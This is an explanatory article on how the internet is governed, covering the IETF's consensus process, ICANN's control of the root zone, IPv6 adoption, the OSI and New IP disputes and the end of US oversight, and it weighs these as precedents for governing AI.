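# Internet governance as a precedent for governing AI

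## What is the distributed model of internet governance, and why compare AI with it?

Internet governance means making and applying the rules that keep the internet working and shape how people use it. No single organization is in charge. Engineers write technical standards in one body, a California nonprofit coordinates domain names, and five regional associations hand out network addresses. Governments debate public policy at the United Nations and in a much older treaty organization for telecommunications. Most of these bodies admit companies, universities and civil society groups, and in at least one of them governments can only advise. Since the 1990s, many governments have wanted to move this authority into one intergovernmental body. They have not succeeded so far, and the distributed arrangement has become a reference point in the debate over who should govern artificial intelligence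 (AI).

Governments agreed on the official definition of internet governance in 2005 in the Tunis Agenda, the closing text of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. The definition covers the "principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that governments, companies and civil society develop "in their respective roles" and that shape the internet's evolution and use. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* repeated it almost word for word in December 2025. The definition is wide enough to include cybercrime, spam and the price of a connection, but the part of internet governance that has to work at all times is much narrower.

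### What everyone on the internet has to agree on

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks that exchange traffic. Their owners buy their own equipment, set their own prices and answer to their own national laws. But a message can cross from one network to another only if the owners have agreed on a few things.

Computers on the internet need shared protocols, which are rules for packaging data, labeling it with a destination and checking that it arrived. A phone from one manufacturer can load a page from another manufacturer's server because both companies followed the same published protocols.

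They also need unique addresses. Every device that others reach directly needs a number that no one else is using, or traffic goes astray. The global record of these numbers was at first a notebook, according to ARIN's *The Big Picture* (2017), a short history from the address registry for North America. When the list outgrew the notebook, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) took over keeping it. NRO's *The Internet Registry System*, from the joint organization of the regional registries, describes how addresses are distributed now. The staff who do IANA's work allocate large blocks to five regional registries. Each registry gives smaller blocks to internet providers and other members that can show a need for them, and the providers assign addresses to their customers.

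Names are for people, who do not remember long numbers. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the address a computer needs, and it works through a hierarchy, read from right to left. To find example.org, a computer first asks a root server which machines hold the list of names ending in .org. It then asks those machines where to look for example.org, and a last query returns the numerical address. (In practice an internet provider's server usually does the asking and remembers the answers for a while.)

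At the top of that hierarchy sits the root zone, a single list of top-level domains. According to IANA's *Root Zone Management*, it consists mainly of delegations, which are entries that assign domains such as .edu or .in to a particular manager. Thousands of root servers around the world answer queries from the list, according to Verisign, the company that maintains the file, so no one machine is critical. But whoever can edit the list can decide whether a top-level domain exists and who runs it. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who took part in many of the disputes over the system, said this power was why an obscure registry drew so much political attention. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he said people saw the DNS as the internet's "one centralized point of control."

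The record-keeping that ensures names, addresses and protocol numbers are unique is called the IANA functions. The work is mostly clerical, but much of the politics in the following decades was about who should supervise it.

### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes the internet's protocols. It has no members, and anyone can join a mailing list and argue. The IETF counts more than 7,000 active participants a year.

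The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the root zone and the policies for generic domains such as .com. An affiliate performs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions for it under contract. ICANN's 16 voting directors come from the groups that run and use the naming and addressing systems. The 184 governments on its Governmental Advisory Committee together send one liaison to the board, who can speak but not vote.

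The five regional internet registries distribute addresses, each in its own part of the world. They are nonprofit associations whose members elect their boards.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency where governments divide up radio frequencies and satellite orbits and negotiate treaty rules for international telecommunications. It includes 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations. These organizations pay fees and join in much of the technical work, but only governments can vote, as Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* points out.

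Governments challenged the whole arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to anyone. Its mandate, as reproduced in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, begins with the word "discuss." The General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025.

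| Body | Who sits in it | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individuals, mostly engineers | No; its standards are voluntary |
| ICANN | Domain businesses, technical experts, civil society and users; governments advise | Yes, by contract, those who sign with it |
| Regional address registries | Network operators and other address holders | Yes, by contract, their own members |
| ITU | Governments vote; companies and universities take part | Yes, member states, by treaty |
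| World Summit (2003–2005) | Governments negotiated; others attended and lobbied | No; its texts are political commitments |
| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone | No; it is for discussion |

The formal power of these bodies is a poor guide to their practical effect. The ITU has the strongest legal instrument of the six, since its constitution makes its regulations binding on every member state, yet it does not run the DNS or write the internet's core protocols. The IETF cannot order anyone to do anything, but equipment makers all over the world build to its documents, for reasons related to how it makes them. ICANN falls between the two. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it holds no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate the content that travels under domain names. It can, however, make and enforce contracts, and a company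 that wants to run a new generic top-level domain can get the contract it needs only from ICANN.

### Two distinctions that people merge

Arguments about these bodies often confuse two questions. The first is how many bodies hold authority over a subject. In centralized governance, a single umbrella body holds it. In distributed governance, several bodies divide it, and none is in charge of the rest. The second question is who makes the rules inside a body. In multilateral governance, governments make them, usually with one vote per state. In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part, and how much influence each has varies from body to body.

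Whether internet governance is open to participants other than states is a separate question from whether it is divided among many organizations. The two are easily confused because the governments that wanted states to control the internet generally also wanted one organization to do it, so defenders of the existing bodies ended up defending both open participation and the division of labor. ICANN is multistakeholder, but its control of the root zone is centralized. There is only one list, ICANN coordinates what goes into it, and an applicant it rejects cannot try a competitor. The ITU is multilateral, yet on internet matters it is one body among many and has no authority over the IETF or ICANN.

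Trade and environmental policy also show that deciding states should make the rules leaves open whether they should do it in one place. Governments make the rules in both, but trade policy is highly centralized under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is scattered over hundreds of agreements, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) observed in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

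Cihon and colleagues treat centralization as a matter of degree. The internet illustrates why this is sensible, because how central a body looks depends on how broadly one defines the subject. ICANN is the only body of its kind if the subject is the root zone, but one of half a dozen if the subject is the internet. Responsibility for even the IANA functions is divided. One organization keeps the records, but the IETF decides what protocol numbers it needs, and the regional registries' communities make the policy for addresses. Political scientists call a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements on one subject a regime complex, and internet governance is a fairly pure example. Cihon and colleagues call it "diffuse," with different venues for technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare, and no body with a mandate to coordinate them.

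The Tunis Agenda, adopted at the World Summit on the Information Society, did not clearly distinguish multilateral from multi-stakeholder governance. In it, governments declared that the international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic." They then reserved policy authority to states as a sovereign right, but a few paragraphs after the first declaration they also called for a "multi-stakeholder approach" at all levels, as far as possible. Supporters of either model could therefore quote the summit in their favor.

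### Where the word "multistakeholder" came from

The engineers and officials who built these institutions did not call them multistakeholder, as Mueller pointed out in a 2024 keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the policy group he runs. He said the people who set up ICANN and the address registries talked about "privatization." The IETF was, if anything, individualist. Its participants spoke for themselves and not for a stakeholder group, and the IETF still expects that even of people whose employers pay them to attend. The plan behind ICANN came from a 1997 Clinton administration policy paper, which rejected government regulation and proposed that the internet's users and builders govern the names through private contracts.

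The label "multistakeholder" came into use between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit. As far as Mueller can tell, it came from the UN summits of the 1990s, which had begun to include civil society. It suited ICANN's defenders, who had to justify a California nonprofit to the governments at the summit, because UN delegates and NGOs already liked the word.

Mueller thinks the word "multistakeholder" did harm, because it describes who gets invited and leaves out who decides. Any organization can consult a wide range of people and call itself multistakeholder. He prefers to speak of self-governance by non-state actors. He is a partisan of that idea, so his account of what the founders wanted deserves some caution, but official texts support his point that the label is vague. ICANN's bylaws commit it to multistakeholder processes that are "led by the private sector," with governments giving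 advice. The UN General Assembly also wants internet governance to stay multistakeholder, but in the same paragraph it reaffirms the Tunis terms, under which policy authority belongs to states. Anyone who proposes a multistakeholder body for AI has yet to say whether governments would advise, hold policy authority, or have some other role.

### One body or several for AI?

The question for AI is whether one body or several should have authority over its risks. Cihon and colleagues asked roughly this in 2020, when AI was already on the agenda of the ITU, the International Labour Organization, UNESCO, several standards bodies and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. None of these was created to govern AI, and most had no effective way to enforce anything.

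People compare AI with the internet partly because the two seem to start from a similar position. Like the internet, AI crosses borders easily, private organizations build it and understand it better than most ministries do, and it changes faster than states can negotiate treaties. Mueller told Hendrix that AI governance in many ways presents the same problem, a global infrastructure that a territorial state finds hard to control, at a time when states are too nationalistic to control it together. People also make the comparison because the internet's institutions have kept names and addresses unique through decades of enormous growth without a world regulator.

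The UN has already begun to build similar institutions for AI. In the resolution that made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, the General Assembly welcomed a Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance for governments and "all relevant stakeholders," and noted the work on an international scientific panel to assess the evidence. At least on paper, a dialogue open to all stakeholders closely resembles the forum, which came out of the Tunis summit.

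Mueller himself does not expect the internet's solution to carry over to AI. In the 2024 speech, he said he laughs at calls for global governance of AI because he cannot see the point of leverage. For the internet, that leverage came from the root zone, the shared list at the top of the naming system. A network that left the system would cut its users off from everyone else, so even parties that distrusted each other had a selfish reason to stay in and bargain. AI has no equivalent, so a company that ignores a common safety rule still has a working model, and may have it sooner than its competitors.

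Security interests make AI harder to govern. Military and intelligence services want to use it, and states with a technological lead have broadly opposed bans on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, as Cihon and colleagues noted. Failures can also harm people who had no part in them. If the IETF publishes a bad protocol, network operators can decline to use it, which usually limits the damage. If one developer releases a system that helps someone mount a serious cyberattack, the victims may include people in countries that followed every rule.

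AI also has fewer major players than the internet. The IETF's thousands of volunteers come from across the industry, and an even larger number of networks adopt their work. The strongest AI systems come from a few frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues already described the supply of computing power and expertise as highly concentrated. It is not obvious whether this concentration favors central or distributed governance. A single authority could monitor a handful of companies far more easily than tens of thousands of networks, but those companies would also know exactly whom to lobby.

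## How does the IETF make standards that nobody is forced to adopt?

Companies adopt the IETF's voluntary standards mainly because a network whose protocols differ from its neighbors' has trouble reaching anyone. Another reason is that engineers write the standards in a way that exposes bad designs to a lot of criticism before anyone depends on them.

### From draft to RFC

Anyone can propose an internet standard by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official status and expires after six months unless updated. The IETF publishes finished documents as Requests for Comments (RFCs), a name that dates from 1969. Some RFCs are standards, while others give information or set out the IETF's own procedures.

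The procedure for making standards is itself an RFC, Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (1996), and an attempt to replace it shows how a proposal starts. By October 2024, Scott Bradner and Rich Salz, an engineer at the network company Akamai, had posted a rewrite as an individual draft, meaning that nobody else had endorsed it. According to a note in the IETF's archived copy, they started with the raw text of the 1996 rules, added the later amendments, and asked a working group what to do next.

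A working group is a set of volunteers with a charter, a mailing list and one or more chairs. In 2025 a working group on process documents adopted the rewrite, which gave the group, rather than the authors, final control over the text. Salz and Bradner's slides, *2026bis Update*, list the open issues, ranging from "random nits" to whether process documents need their own category. By July 2026 the draft was in its twelfth version. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed it as in working group last call, when the chairs ask for any remaining objections.

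According to *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), the working group then recommends its document to an area director, one of the engineers who each oversee a branch of the IETF's work. The area directors sit on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which announces another last call, this time to the whole IETF. It lasts at least two weeks, and anyone may comment. The IESG then decides whether the document is good enough and whether the IETF has reached consensus on it, and can approve it or send it back.

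Those later stages are easier to see in a finished example, Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), an essay on how the organization makes decisions. It is an informational document, not a standard, and was sponsored by an area director rather than a working group. Resnick had posted a draft by March 2013. The IESG issued its *Last Call* (2013) on October 7, and a reviewer marked the text ready, "w/issues." Resnick revised it twice before the IESG's *Document Action* (2014) announced its approval on April 28. Editing took until late June, according to the IETF's log. Even for this nonbinding essay, the process took about 15 months.

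A new protocol normally starts as a Proposed Standard, which usually doesn't require a working implementation. To become a full Internet Standard, it must wait at least six months and have at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely used. Many protocols that the internet relies on never become full standards. A participant who thinks the group has made a technical mistake can appeal to the chair, then the area director, then the IESG, and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior committee whose ruling on technical merit is final.

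### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF makes these decisions by rough consensus rather than by vote. It has no members, so it could not say who was entitled to vote. The approach goes back to a talk that Dave Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, gave to an IETF meeting in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

Under rough consensus, the group has to answer every technical objection but does not have to satisfy every objector. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, because in engineering someone always prefers another design. The chair can declare rough consensus over an objection only if the group has considered it and has a good reason to go ahead regardless.

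This makes numbers matter much less than in a vote. Resnick imagines a group in which 100 people want to publish a protocol and a few point out that it could congest the network and has no way to back off. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus. He also imagines an engineer who has lost an argument about an algorithm and gets 100 colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to email the list in his support. The chair asks each of them for a new technical reason and hears nothing back, so the handful of experts who settled the question earlier still have rough consensus.

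The chair of an IETF group may also gauge the room by asking supporters of each option to hum in turn, which gives an impression of how strong the support is without producing a count. Resnick wants chairs to use the hum to decide which objections to discuss first. He rules out deals in which two factions drop their objections to each other's proposals and include both, because that leaves two unsolved problems in the standard instead of one.

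This gives a lot of power to the chair, who has to judge whether an objection has been answered or people are just tired of hearing it. Resnick wrote the essay because he thought the practice was slipping and many IETF decisions had become indistinguishable from votes. His reading was also stricter than the IETF's older guidelines, which referred to the group's "dominant view" and gave the rule of thumb that 51% was too little for rough consensus and 99% more than enough. His account is therefore better evidence of what the IETF aims for than of what happens in every working group, particularly where participants' employers stand to gain or lose money from the result.

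"Running code" means that a working design counts for more than one that looks good on paper. In recent years engineers have increasingly written the software and the standard at the same time. The IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), a letter to the ITU, gives three examples: HTTP/2, which carries web pages; TLS 1.3, which encrypts connections; and QUIC, a newer way of moving data. Dozens of teams built trial versions of these while the standards were still being drafted, and the problems they found led to changes in the drafts.

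### Why a network adopts what nobody requires

A good process explains why IETF standards are usually sound, but many sound standards go unused. The successful ones spread more because each network gains by using the same standard as the others, as a small game with invented numbers can show.

Suppose networks A and B each run their own protocol and are considering whether to adopt a published standard. Traffic among a network's own customers is worth 4 to it. Reaching the other network's customers is worth another 6, but only if both networks use the standard. A network that keeps its own protocol saves 1 in conversion costs. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

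| | B adopts the standard | B keeps its own protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the standard | 10, 10 | 4, 5 |
| A keeps its own protocol | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

Once both have adopted the standard, each gets 10. If A then goes back to its own protocol while B stays, A saves 1, loses 6 and ends up with 5. B would lose just as much by leaving. Since neither can do better by switching alone, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has to enforce it.

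The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. If both networks keep their own protocols they get 5 each, and whichever one switches alone drops to 4. So the game explains why a shared standard lasts, but not how networks come to adopt it. That depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 4 + 6*p* to A on average and holding out is worth 5, so A should adopt if *p* is more than one in six. The IETF's way of working helps companies reach this low threshold. An engineer who has spent two years on a mailing list with competitors, testing trial versions against theirs, has a fair idea of which of them will adopt the standard.

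The protocols that AI agents from different companies use to exchange messages have a similar structure. But the argument works only if the adopter benefits, and people have much less reason to adopt a security standard that mainly protects other people's networks.

### IPv6, a standard that half the internet put off

The best-known example of slow adoption is the replacement of IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that has carried most traffic since the 1980s. IPv4 uses 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion addresses, and by 1990 engineers could see that this would not be enough. The IETF settled on a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. It published a first specification in December 1995 and a revised one in December 1998.

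In *What's going on with IPv6?*, Huston (2025), chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, recalls that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the move to IPv6 would take more than five years. When he extended the recent adoption trend in a straight line, it reached 100% in 2045.

Estimates of IPv6 adoption in 2026 depend on how it is measured. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reported that on March 28 the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.10%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower figure of 42% of the world's users, based on its own measurements and weighted by each country's online population. Adoption also varies widely between countries. For example, Ford put France at 73% and Spain at 10%.

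These are shares of users, and IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower. In a mailing-list post, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, Bush (2026) pointed out that IPv6 made up only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to one another. Figures from exchanges probably understate IPv6 use, though. In a comment under APNIC's article, Jordi Palet noted that the big video and content companies use IPv6 and keep copies of their material close to viewers, so a film may cross an exchange once and then go out to customers many times.

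IPv4's users had little reason to switch quickly. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), also by Huston, describes IPv6 as essentially IPv4 with bigger addresses, no faster and no more secure. Its main benefit was avoiding a future address shortage, which network operators had cheaper ways to delay. They handed out addresses in smaller blocks and installed network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. By 2024 about 20 billion devices were using some 3 billion IPv4 addresses. An operator could install NAT without waiting for anyone else, while IPv6 was of little use until others had it too. Application writers waited for operating systems to support IPv6, operating system makers waited for internet providers, and the providers waited for applications.

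The payoffs are different here because the networks already share a protocol. Suppose A and B both run IPv4 and get 10 each. The two versions are not directly compatible, so a network that adds IPv6 has to keep IPv4 as well, and running both lowers its payoff by 1. If only one network adds IPv6, it gets 9. If both do, and the extra addresses are worth 2 to each, they get 11 each. Adding IPv6 is then worthwhile only if the other network is more likely than not to do the same. If NAT reduces the benefit from 2 to less than 1, adding IPv6 is not worthwhile even when everyone else has done it.

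IPv6 adoption picked up when the costs changed. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, and 4G mobile networks, unlike 3G ones, could carry both versions at no extra cost. IPv6 use rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. Newer companies with no old network, such as Reliance Jio in India, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start. APNIC's 2026 article argues that the slow pace is not a failure, since each operator was right to get full use out of equipment it had already bought. That is a fair defense of the operators, but it is less reassuring about voluntary standards, because the engineers had identified a shared problem two decades before the addresses ran out and had no way to make anyone act on it.

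### OSI against TCP/IP

The internet's protocols once had an official rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, began work on it in 1977, and the ITU's committee for telephone standards joined in. IBM and its competitors were selling networks that worked properly only with their own machines, so OSI was meant to be a complete set of networking standards that any manufacturer could use. In 1984 ISO published a model that divided networking into seven layers, and committees began writing protocols for each.

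Governments used their purchasing to promote OSI. From August 1990 a US rule made federal agencies require it when they bought new network systems, and European governments had similar policies. The engineers who worked on TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols, objected that committees were standardizing designs that hardly anyone had tried. Their own protocols already worked. The ARPANET, the US military research network that grew into the internet, had switched to TCP/IP on January 1, 1983, and the University of California, Berkeley, included it in the version of Unix it distributed that year. OSI products came late and were often expensive, and a university that bought them found few others to connect to. Many federal agencies kept buying TCP/IP despite the rule, and the US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

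The US government backed both TCP/IP and OSI, so the success of TCP/IP was not simply a victory of volunteers over the state. The Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP and ordered ARPANET sites to switch to it. The National Science Foundation required it on the university network that the agency began building in 1985. These two large public customers guaranteed that early adopters would have others to communicate with. The federal OSI mandate failed because a working network already existed by then, and buyers would have had to leave it.

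In June 1992, with IPv4 addresses running short, the IAB proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on an OSI protocol. Many IETF participants were furious about the choice and about a small board making it. Clark gave his talk about kings and presidents at the IETF's meeting the following month. The board backed down, and the IETF later moved the power to approve standards from the IAB to the IESG. In 1994 the IETF chose a smaller change, which became IPv6. Parts of the OSI effort did survive. Browsers check a website's identity using certificates in a format that the ITU and ISO developed for OSI directories.

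### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei asked the ITU to begin work on a redesigned Internet Protocol, which it called New IP. China Mobile, China Unicom and CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, backed the request, according to the Internet Society, the IETF's parent nonprofit. Huawei argued that the existing protocols could not support holographic calls, remote surgery and other services it expected by 2030. New IP would use addresses of varying length, guarantee delivery times, and link many networks that each ran their own protocols.

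This was forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the body most likely to decide it in one's favor. The IETF maintains the Internet Protocol, and in March 2020 it told the ITU that it had received no formal proposal along these lines and saw no evidence that the internet needed a new top-down design. It pointed out that billions of sensors and other small devices were already online, and that no protocol could deliver a message across the world in under a millisecond, because light does not travel that fast. It also warned that networks with incompatible addresses would be isolated from one another except through complicated and fragile translators.

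ETNO, which represents Europe's telecom operators, also opposed the plan. Its members feared having to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. Hogewoning, writing for Europe's address registry, thought the technology less dangerous than the beliefs behind it, which he saw as a break with openness and user control. TIA, an American trade association, objected on political grounds in *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control*.

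In July 2020 the sponsors renamed the proposal Future Vertical Communication Networks. They later filed a paper on how it differed from New IP, though an ITU study group's report described it as "formerly named" New IP. The proposal had support beyond China. The ITU's register for a December 2020 meeting lists a paper from ten African states, including Nigeria and Tanzania, with "support" in its title.

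The ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting* (2020) records that on December 18, 2020, 116 delegates from 34 countries reached no consensus on the proposed New IP work, on putting it to member states, or even on continuing to discuss it before the next ITU standards assembly. A second study group also turned it down. New IP therefore failed inside an intergovernmental body because enough delegates kept objecting. Pieces of it soon came back, and by March 2021 an ITU group had received a proposal for "polymorphic networking", according to the Internet Society.

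ITU approval alone would not have required network operators to adopt New IP, because the ITU's technical standards, like the IETF's, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Slides published by ICANN in 2021 cited the IPv6 transition, by then 25 years old, as evidence of how hard it is to replace the Internet Protocol. That difficulty would slow the adoption of a better design as much as a worse one. But operators who had been slow to adopt a successor that the IETF recommended were unlikely to rush to adopt one that it opposed.

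## How did ICANN gain control of the domain name system, and who can hold it to account?

The internet needs a single root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com. If two lists assigned .web to different companies, the same name would lead to different websites depending on which list a computer consulted. The IETF can publish a protocol and let networks decide whether to use it, because old and new protocols can run side by side, but somebody has to decide what goes into the root zone. In the mid-1990s, nobody had clear authority to do that.

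### The 1997 plan and the ITU's part in it

Jon Postel, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, had looked after the internet's names and numbers since he was a graduate student, under contracts with the US Defense Department's research agency. People called this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, but it was not a legal entity. Network Solutions, a Virginia company, registered names ending in .com, .net and .org under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. From 1995 the foundation let the company charge $50 a year for each name. Customers who disliked the price had few alternatives, and trademark owners were finding that strangers had registered their brands.

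In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 150 new top-level domains, run by as many as 50 competing companies. Many engineers disliked the plan, and that September IANA and the Internet Society set up a committee to find another one. The ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) took part. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the committee's plan, which was to start with seven new domains. Competing companies called registrars would sell names in all of them, and WIPO would arrange mediation and arbitration when a trademark owner objected to a registration.

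The committee wrote the plan into an agreement that companies and public bodies could sign, the Generic Top Level Domain Memorandum of Understanding (gTLD-MoU). The ITU's formal role was small. In *Internet Governance* (1997), a speech to signatories in Geneva, the ITU's secretary-general, Pekka Tarjanne, listed three tasks: inviting organizations to sign, keeping the list of signatories, and helping them cooperate. He complained that the existing system was dominated by one country and depended on a few people doing the job "largely by historical accident." He also suggested that the agreement could set a precedent for later disputes, including disputes over electronic commerce and online content.

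Tarjanne called the method "voluntary multilateralism." The parties that want a solution sign first and settle the details later, and the solution then succeeds or fails in the market. This was an odd method for the head of a treaty organization to promote, because it let him proceed without a vote by the governments he worked for.

The US government objected to this. *US Seeks Alternative Domain Name Plan* (Vesely, 1997) reports that on May 2, 1997, the day after the Geneva meeting ended, an unnamed official told Wired that a central problem was the role the plan gave the ITU and WIPO without their member states' approval. The first US complaint was therefore that the ITU's staff had gone ahead without governments, but a year later US policy was that governments should stay out of managing domain names altogether.

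### How the US government created ICANN

On July 1, 1997, President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize the domain name system. The department's first draft, NTIA's *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), became known as the Green Paper. It proposed that the US government, working with IANA, create up to five new domains and set entry requirements for registrars. Most commenters on the new domains, American or not, thought a new, more representative organization should decide on them instead.

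NTIA dropped both ideas from its final policy, the White Paper of June 1998. It invited the internet's builders and users to form a private nonprofit corporation that would oversee the root, allocate address blocks to the regional registries, set policy for new top-level domains, and coordinate protocol numbers. The corporation would have an international board but be headquartered in the United States. Governments could take part only as advisers or ordinary internet users. NTIA doubted that "one plan or one body" should govern the internet, but it wanted a single organization in charge of the root.

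Postel and his advisers set up ICANN as a California nonprofit that fall, a few weeks before he died. On November 25 the Commerce Department recognized the new corporation by signing a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with it. A contract for the IANA functions followed on February 9, 2000, according to RIPE's *Status of Transition from USG*, slides from a meeting of Europe's network operators.

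Network Solutions at first refused to recognize ICANN. It ran the .com database and the server that held the master copy of the root, so ICANN had little leverage over it. The US government had more leverage because Network Solutions did this work under a federal agreement. On September 28, 1999, Daley announced a settlement among the three (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce William M. Daley*, 1999). According to ITU's *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses* (2000), Network Solutions recognized ICANN, accepted its future policies and agreed to help pay for it, and kept the .com registry until at least November 2003. ICANN's authority over the most valuable part of the naming system therefore began with a private contract reached under government pressure.

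The new arrangement also kept much of the plan it replaced. The ITU pointed out that both the shared database with competing registrars and the uniform procedure for trademark disputes originated with the 1997 committee. Network Solutions had called the shared database "unworkable."

NTIA had set September 30, 2000 as the latest date for the US government to withdraw, but the government did not withdraw until 2016. In the 1999 negotiations, the Commerce Department said it had no plans to transfer its policy authority over the root to anyone. Other governments had reason to care because, in the ITU's view, deleting a country's domain from the root would come close to disconnecting that country from the internet.

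### How ICANN's rules reach a domain holder

ICANN cannot regulate, so it works through a chain of contracts. The company that keeps the database for a top-level domain is called a registry. To get a new generic domain into the root, a registry must sign an agreement that requires it to deal only with registrars that ICANN has accredited. To become accredited, a registrar must agree to put certain terms into its contracts with customers. The customers never sign anything with ICANN, but a registrar that leaves out the terms can lose its accreditation, and then it can't sell names in these domains.

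One of those terms is the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), the rule for trademark disputes. The White Paper called for a uniform policy, WIPO recommended one, and ICANN put it into effect in December 1999. Anyone who registers a .com name agrees to let an outside panel rule on a trademark owner's complaint about it. The owner has to prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. The panel can only cancel the registration or transfer it. The registrar then carries out the decision unless the holder goes to court within ten business days.

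By May 2000 trademark owners had filed more than 850 of these cases, over more than 1,200 names, and had won most of those decided. *Employee’s Unauthorized Domain Transfer is a “New Registration”*, from the Internet Commerce Association, describes a recent case. A freight company complained that a former employee controlled nomadfreight.com and had changed its settings in April 2026, causing other mail servers to reject the company's email. The former employee did not reply, and the panel found no genuine business use of the name. It counted the unauthorized transfer as a new registration, because a name first registered honestly would otherwise not meet the test of bad faith.

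The chain does not cover everything. National governments set policy for their own country-code domains, such as .fr, and the White Paper did not change that. US courts can also bypass ICANN. Under a 1999 US law, a trademark owner can sue over a domain name in the place where the name's registry or registrar is located, even if the holder lives abroad. The .com registry is in Virginia, so every .com name is potentially within reach of a US court. The Clinton administration opposed the law because it wanted ICANN to handle such disputes, but Congress attached the law to bills the president wanted to sign.

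### Governments as advisers

ICANN's first bylaws provided for a Governmental Advisory Committee. The ITU's staff, who attended its meetings, reported that they were not sure why ICANN had such a committee, given how firmly the US had insisted on keeping governments out of management. Only 25 to 30 governments and international organizations took an active part in the committee in 2000.

The committee has the most influence when no member formally objects to its advice. Since 2016 the board has needed a 60% vote to reject this consensus advice, and it then has to look for a solution that both sides can accept. A single government can prevent consensus, so a country with an ally on the committee has some protection against such advice.

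The fight over .amazon tested how far the board had to follow such advice. Amazon, the retailer, applied for the domain in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and the people who live there. The US government at first blocked a consensus against the application, but it stopped blocking it in July 2013, and the committee advised ICANN to refuse. The board rejected the application in 2014. Amazon took the decision to independent review, ICANN's form of arbitration, and won in 2017. The panel found that the board had given "complete deference" to the governments instead of using its own judgment, according to ICANNWiki, a volunteer encyclopedia. The board then spent almost two years encouraging Amazon and the governments to reach a deal. They did not reach one, and in 2019 the board let the application proceed over the governments' objections.

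A panel had already made a similar finding about .africa in 2015. According to a summary by Domain Incite, a trade news site, the panel found that ICANN had accepted the governments' unexplained advice without even basic checks. The two rulings mean ICANN's board cannot treat governments' advice as an order. Governments can still get most of what they want, though, because an applicant needs years and a lot of money to win such a case.

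### The end of US oversight

Under its contract, ICANN sent each proposed change to the root zone to NTIA. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, then authorized Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, to make the change. This review was mostly a formality, but only the US government had this role, and other governments had attacked the arrangement at the World Summit.

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had copied, revealing mass surveillance of internet traffic. The agency had not needed the root zone for this, but the US found it much harder to present itself as a neutral steward afterward. On October 7 the leaders of ICANN, the IETF, the five address registries and other technical organizations issued the Montevideo Statement. They warned that surveillance was undermining users'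 trust and called for faster globalization of ICANN and the IANA functions, so the US could no longer say that only rival governments wanted the contract to end.

ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, went to Brazil that week to see President Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the United States had monitored. They agreed to hold a conference, NETmundial, which met in São Paulo in April 2014. Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts each had their own microphone and took turns speaking. The closing statement supported multistakeholder governance but was not binding. Russia, Cuba and India withheld their support.

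On March 14, 2014, the US government's NTIA announced that it intended to give up its oversight role, and asked ICANN to organize work on a plan to replace it. The plan had to have broad support in the internet community, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, meet the needs of the organizations that use IANA's services, and keep the internet open. NTIA added that it would not accept any plan that replaced NTIA with governments or an intergovernmental organization.

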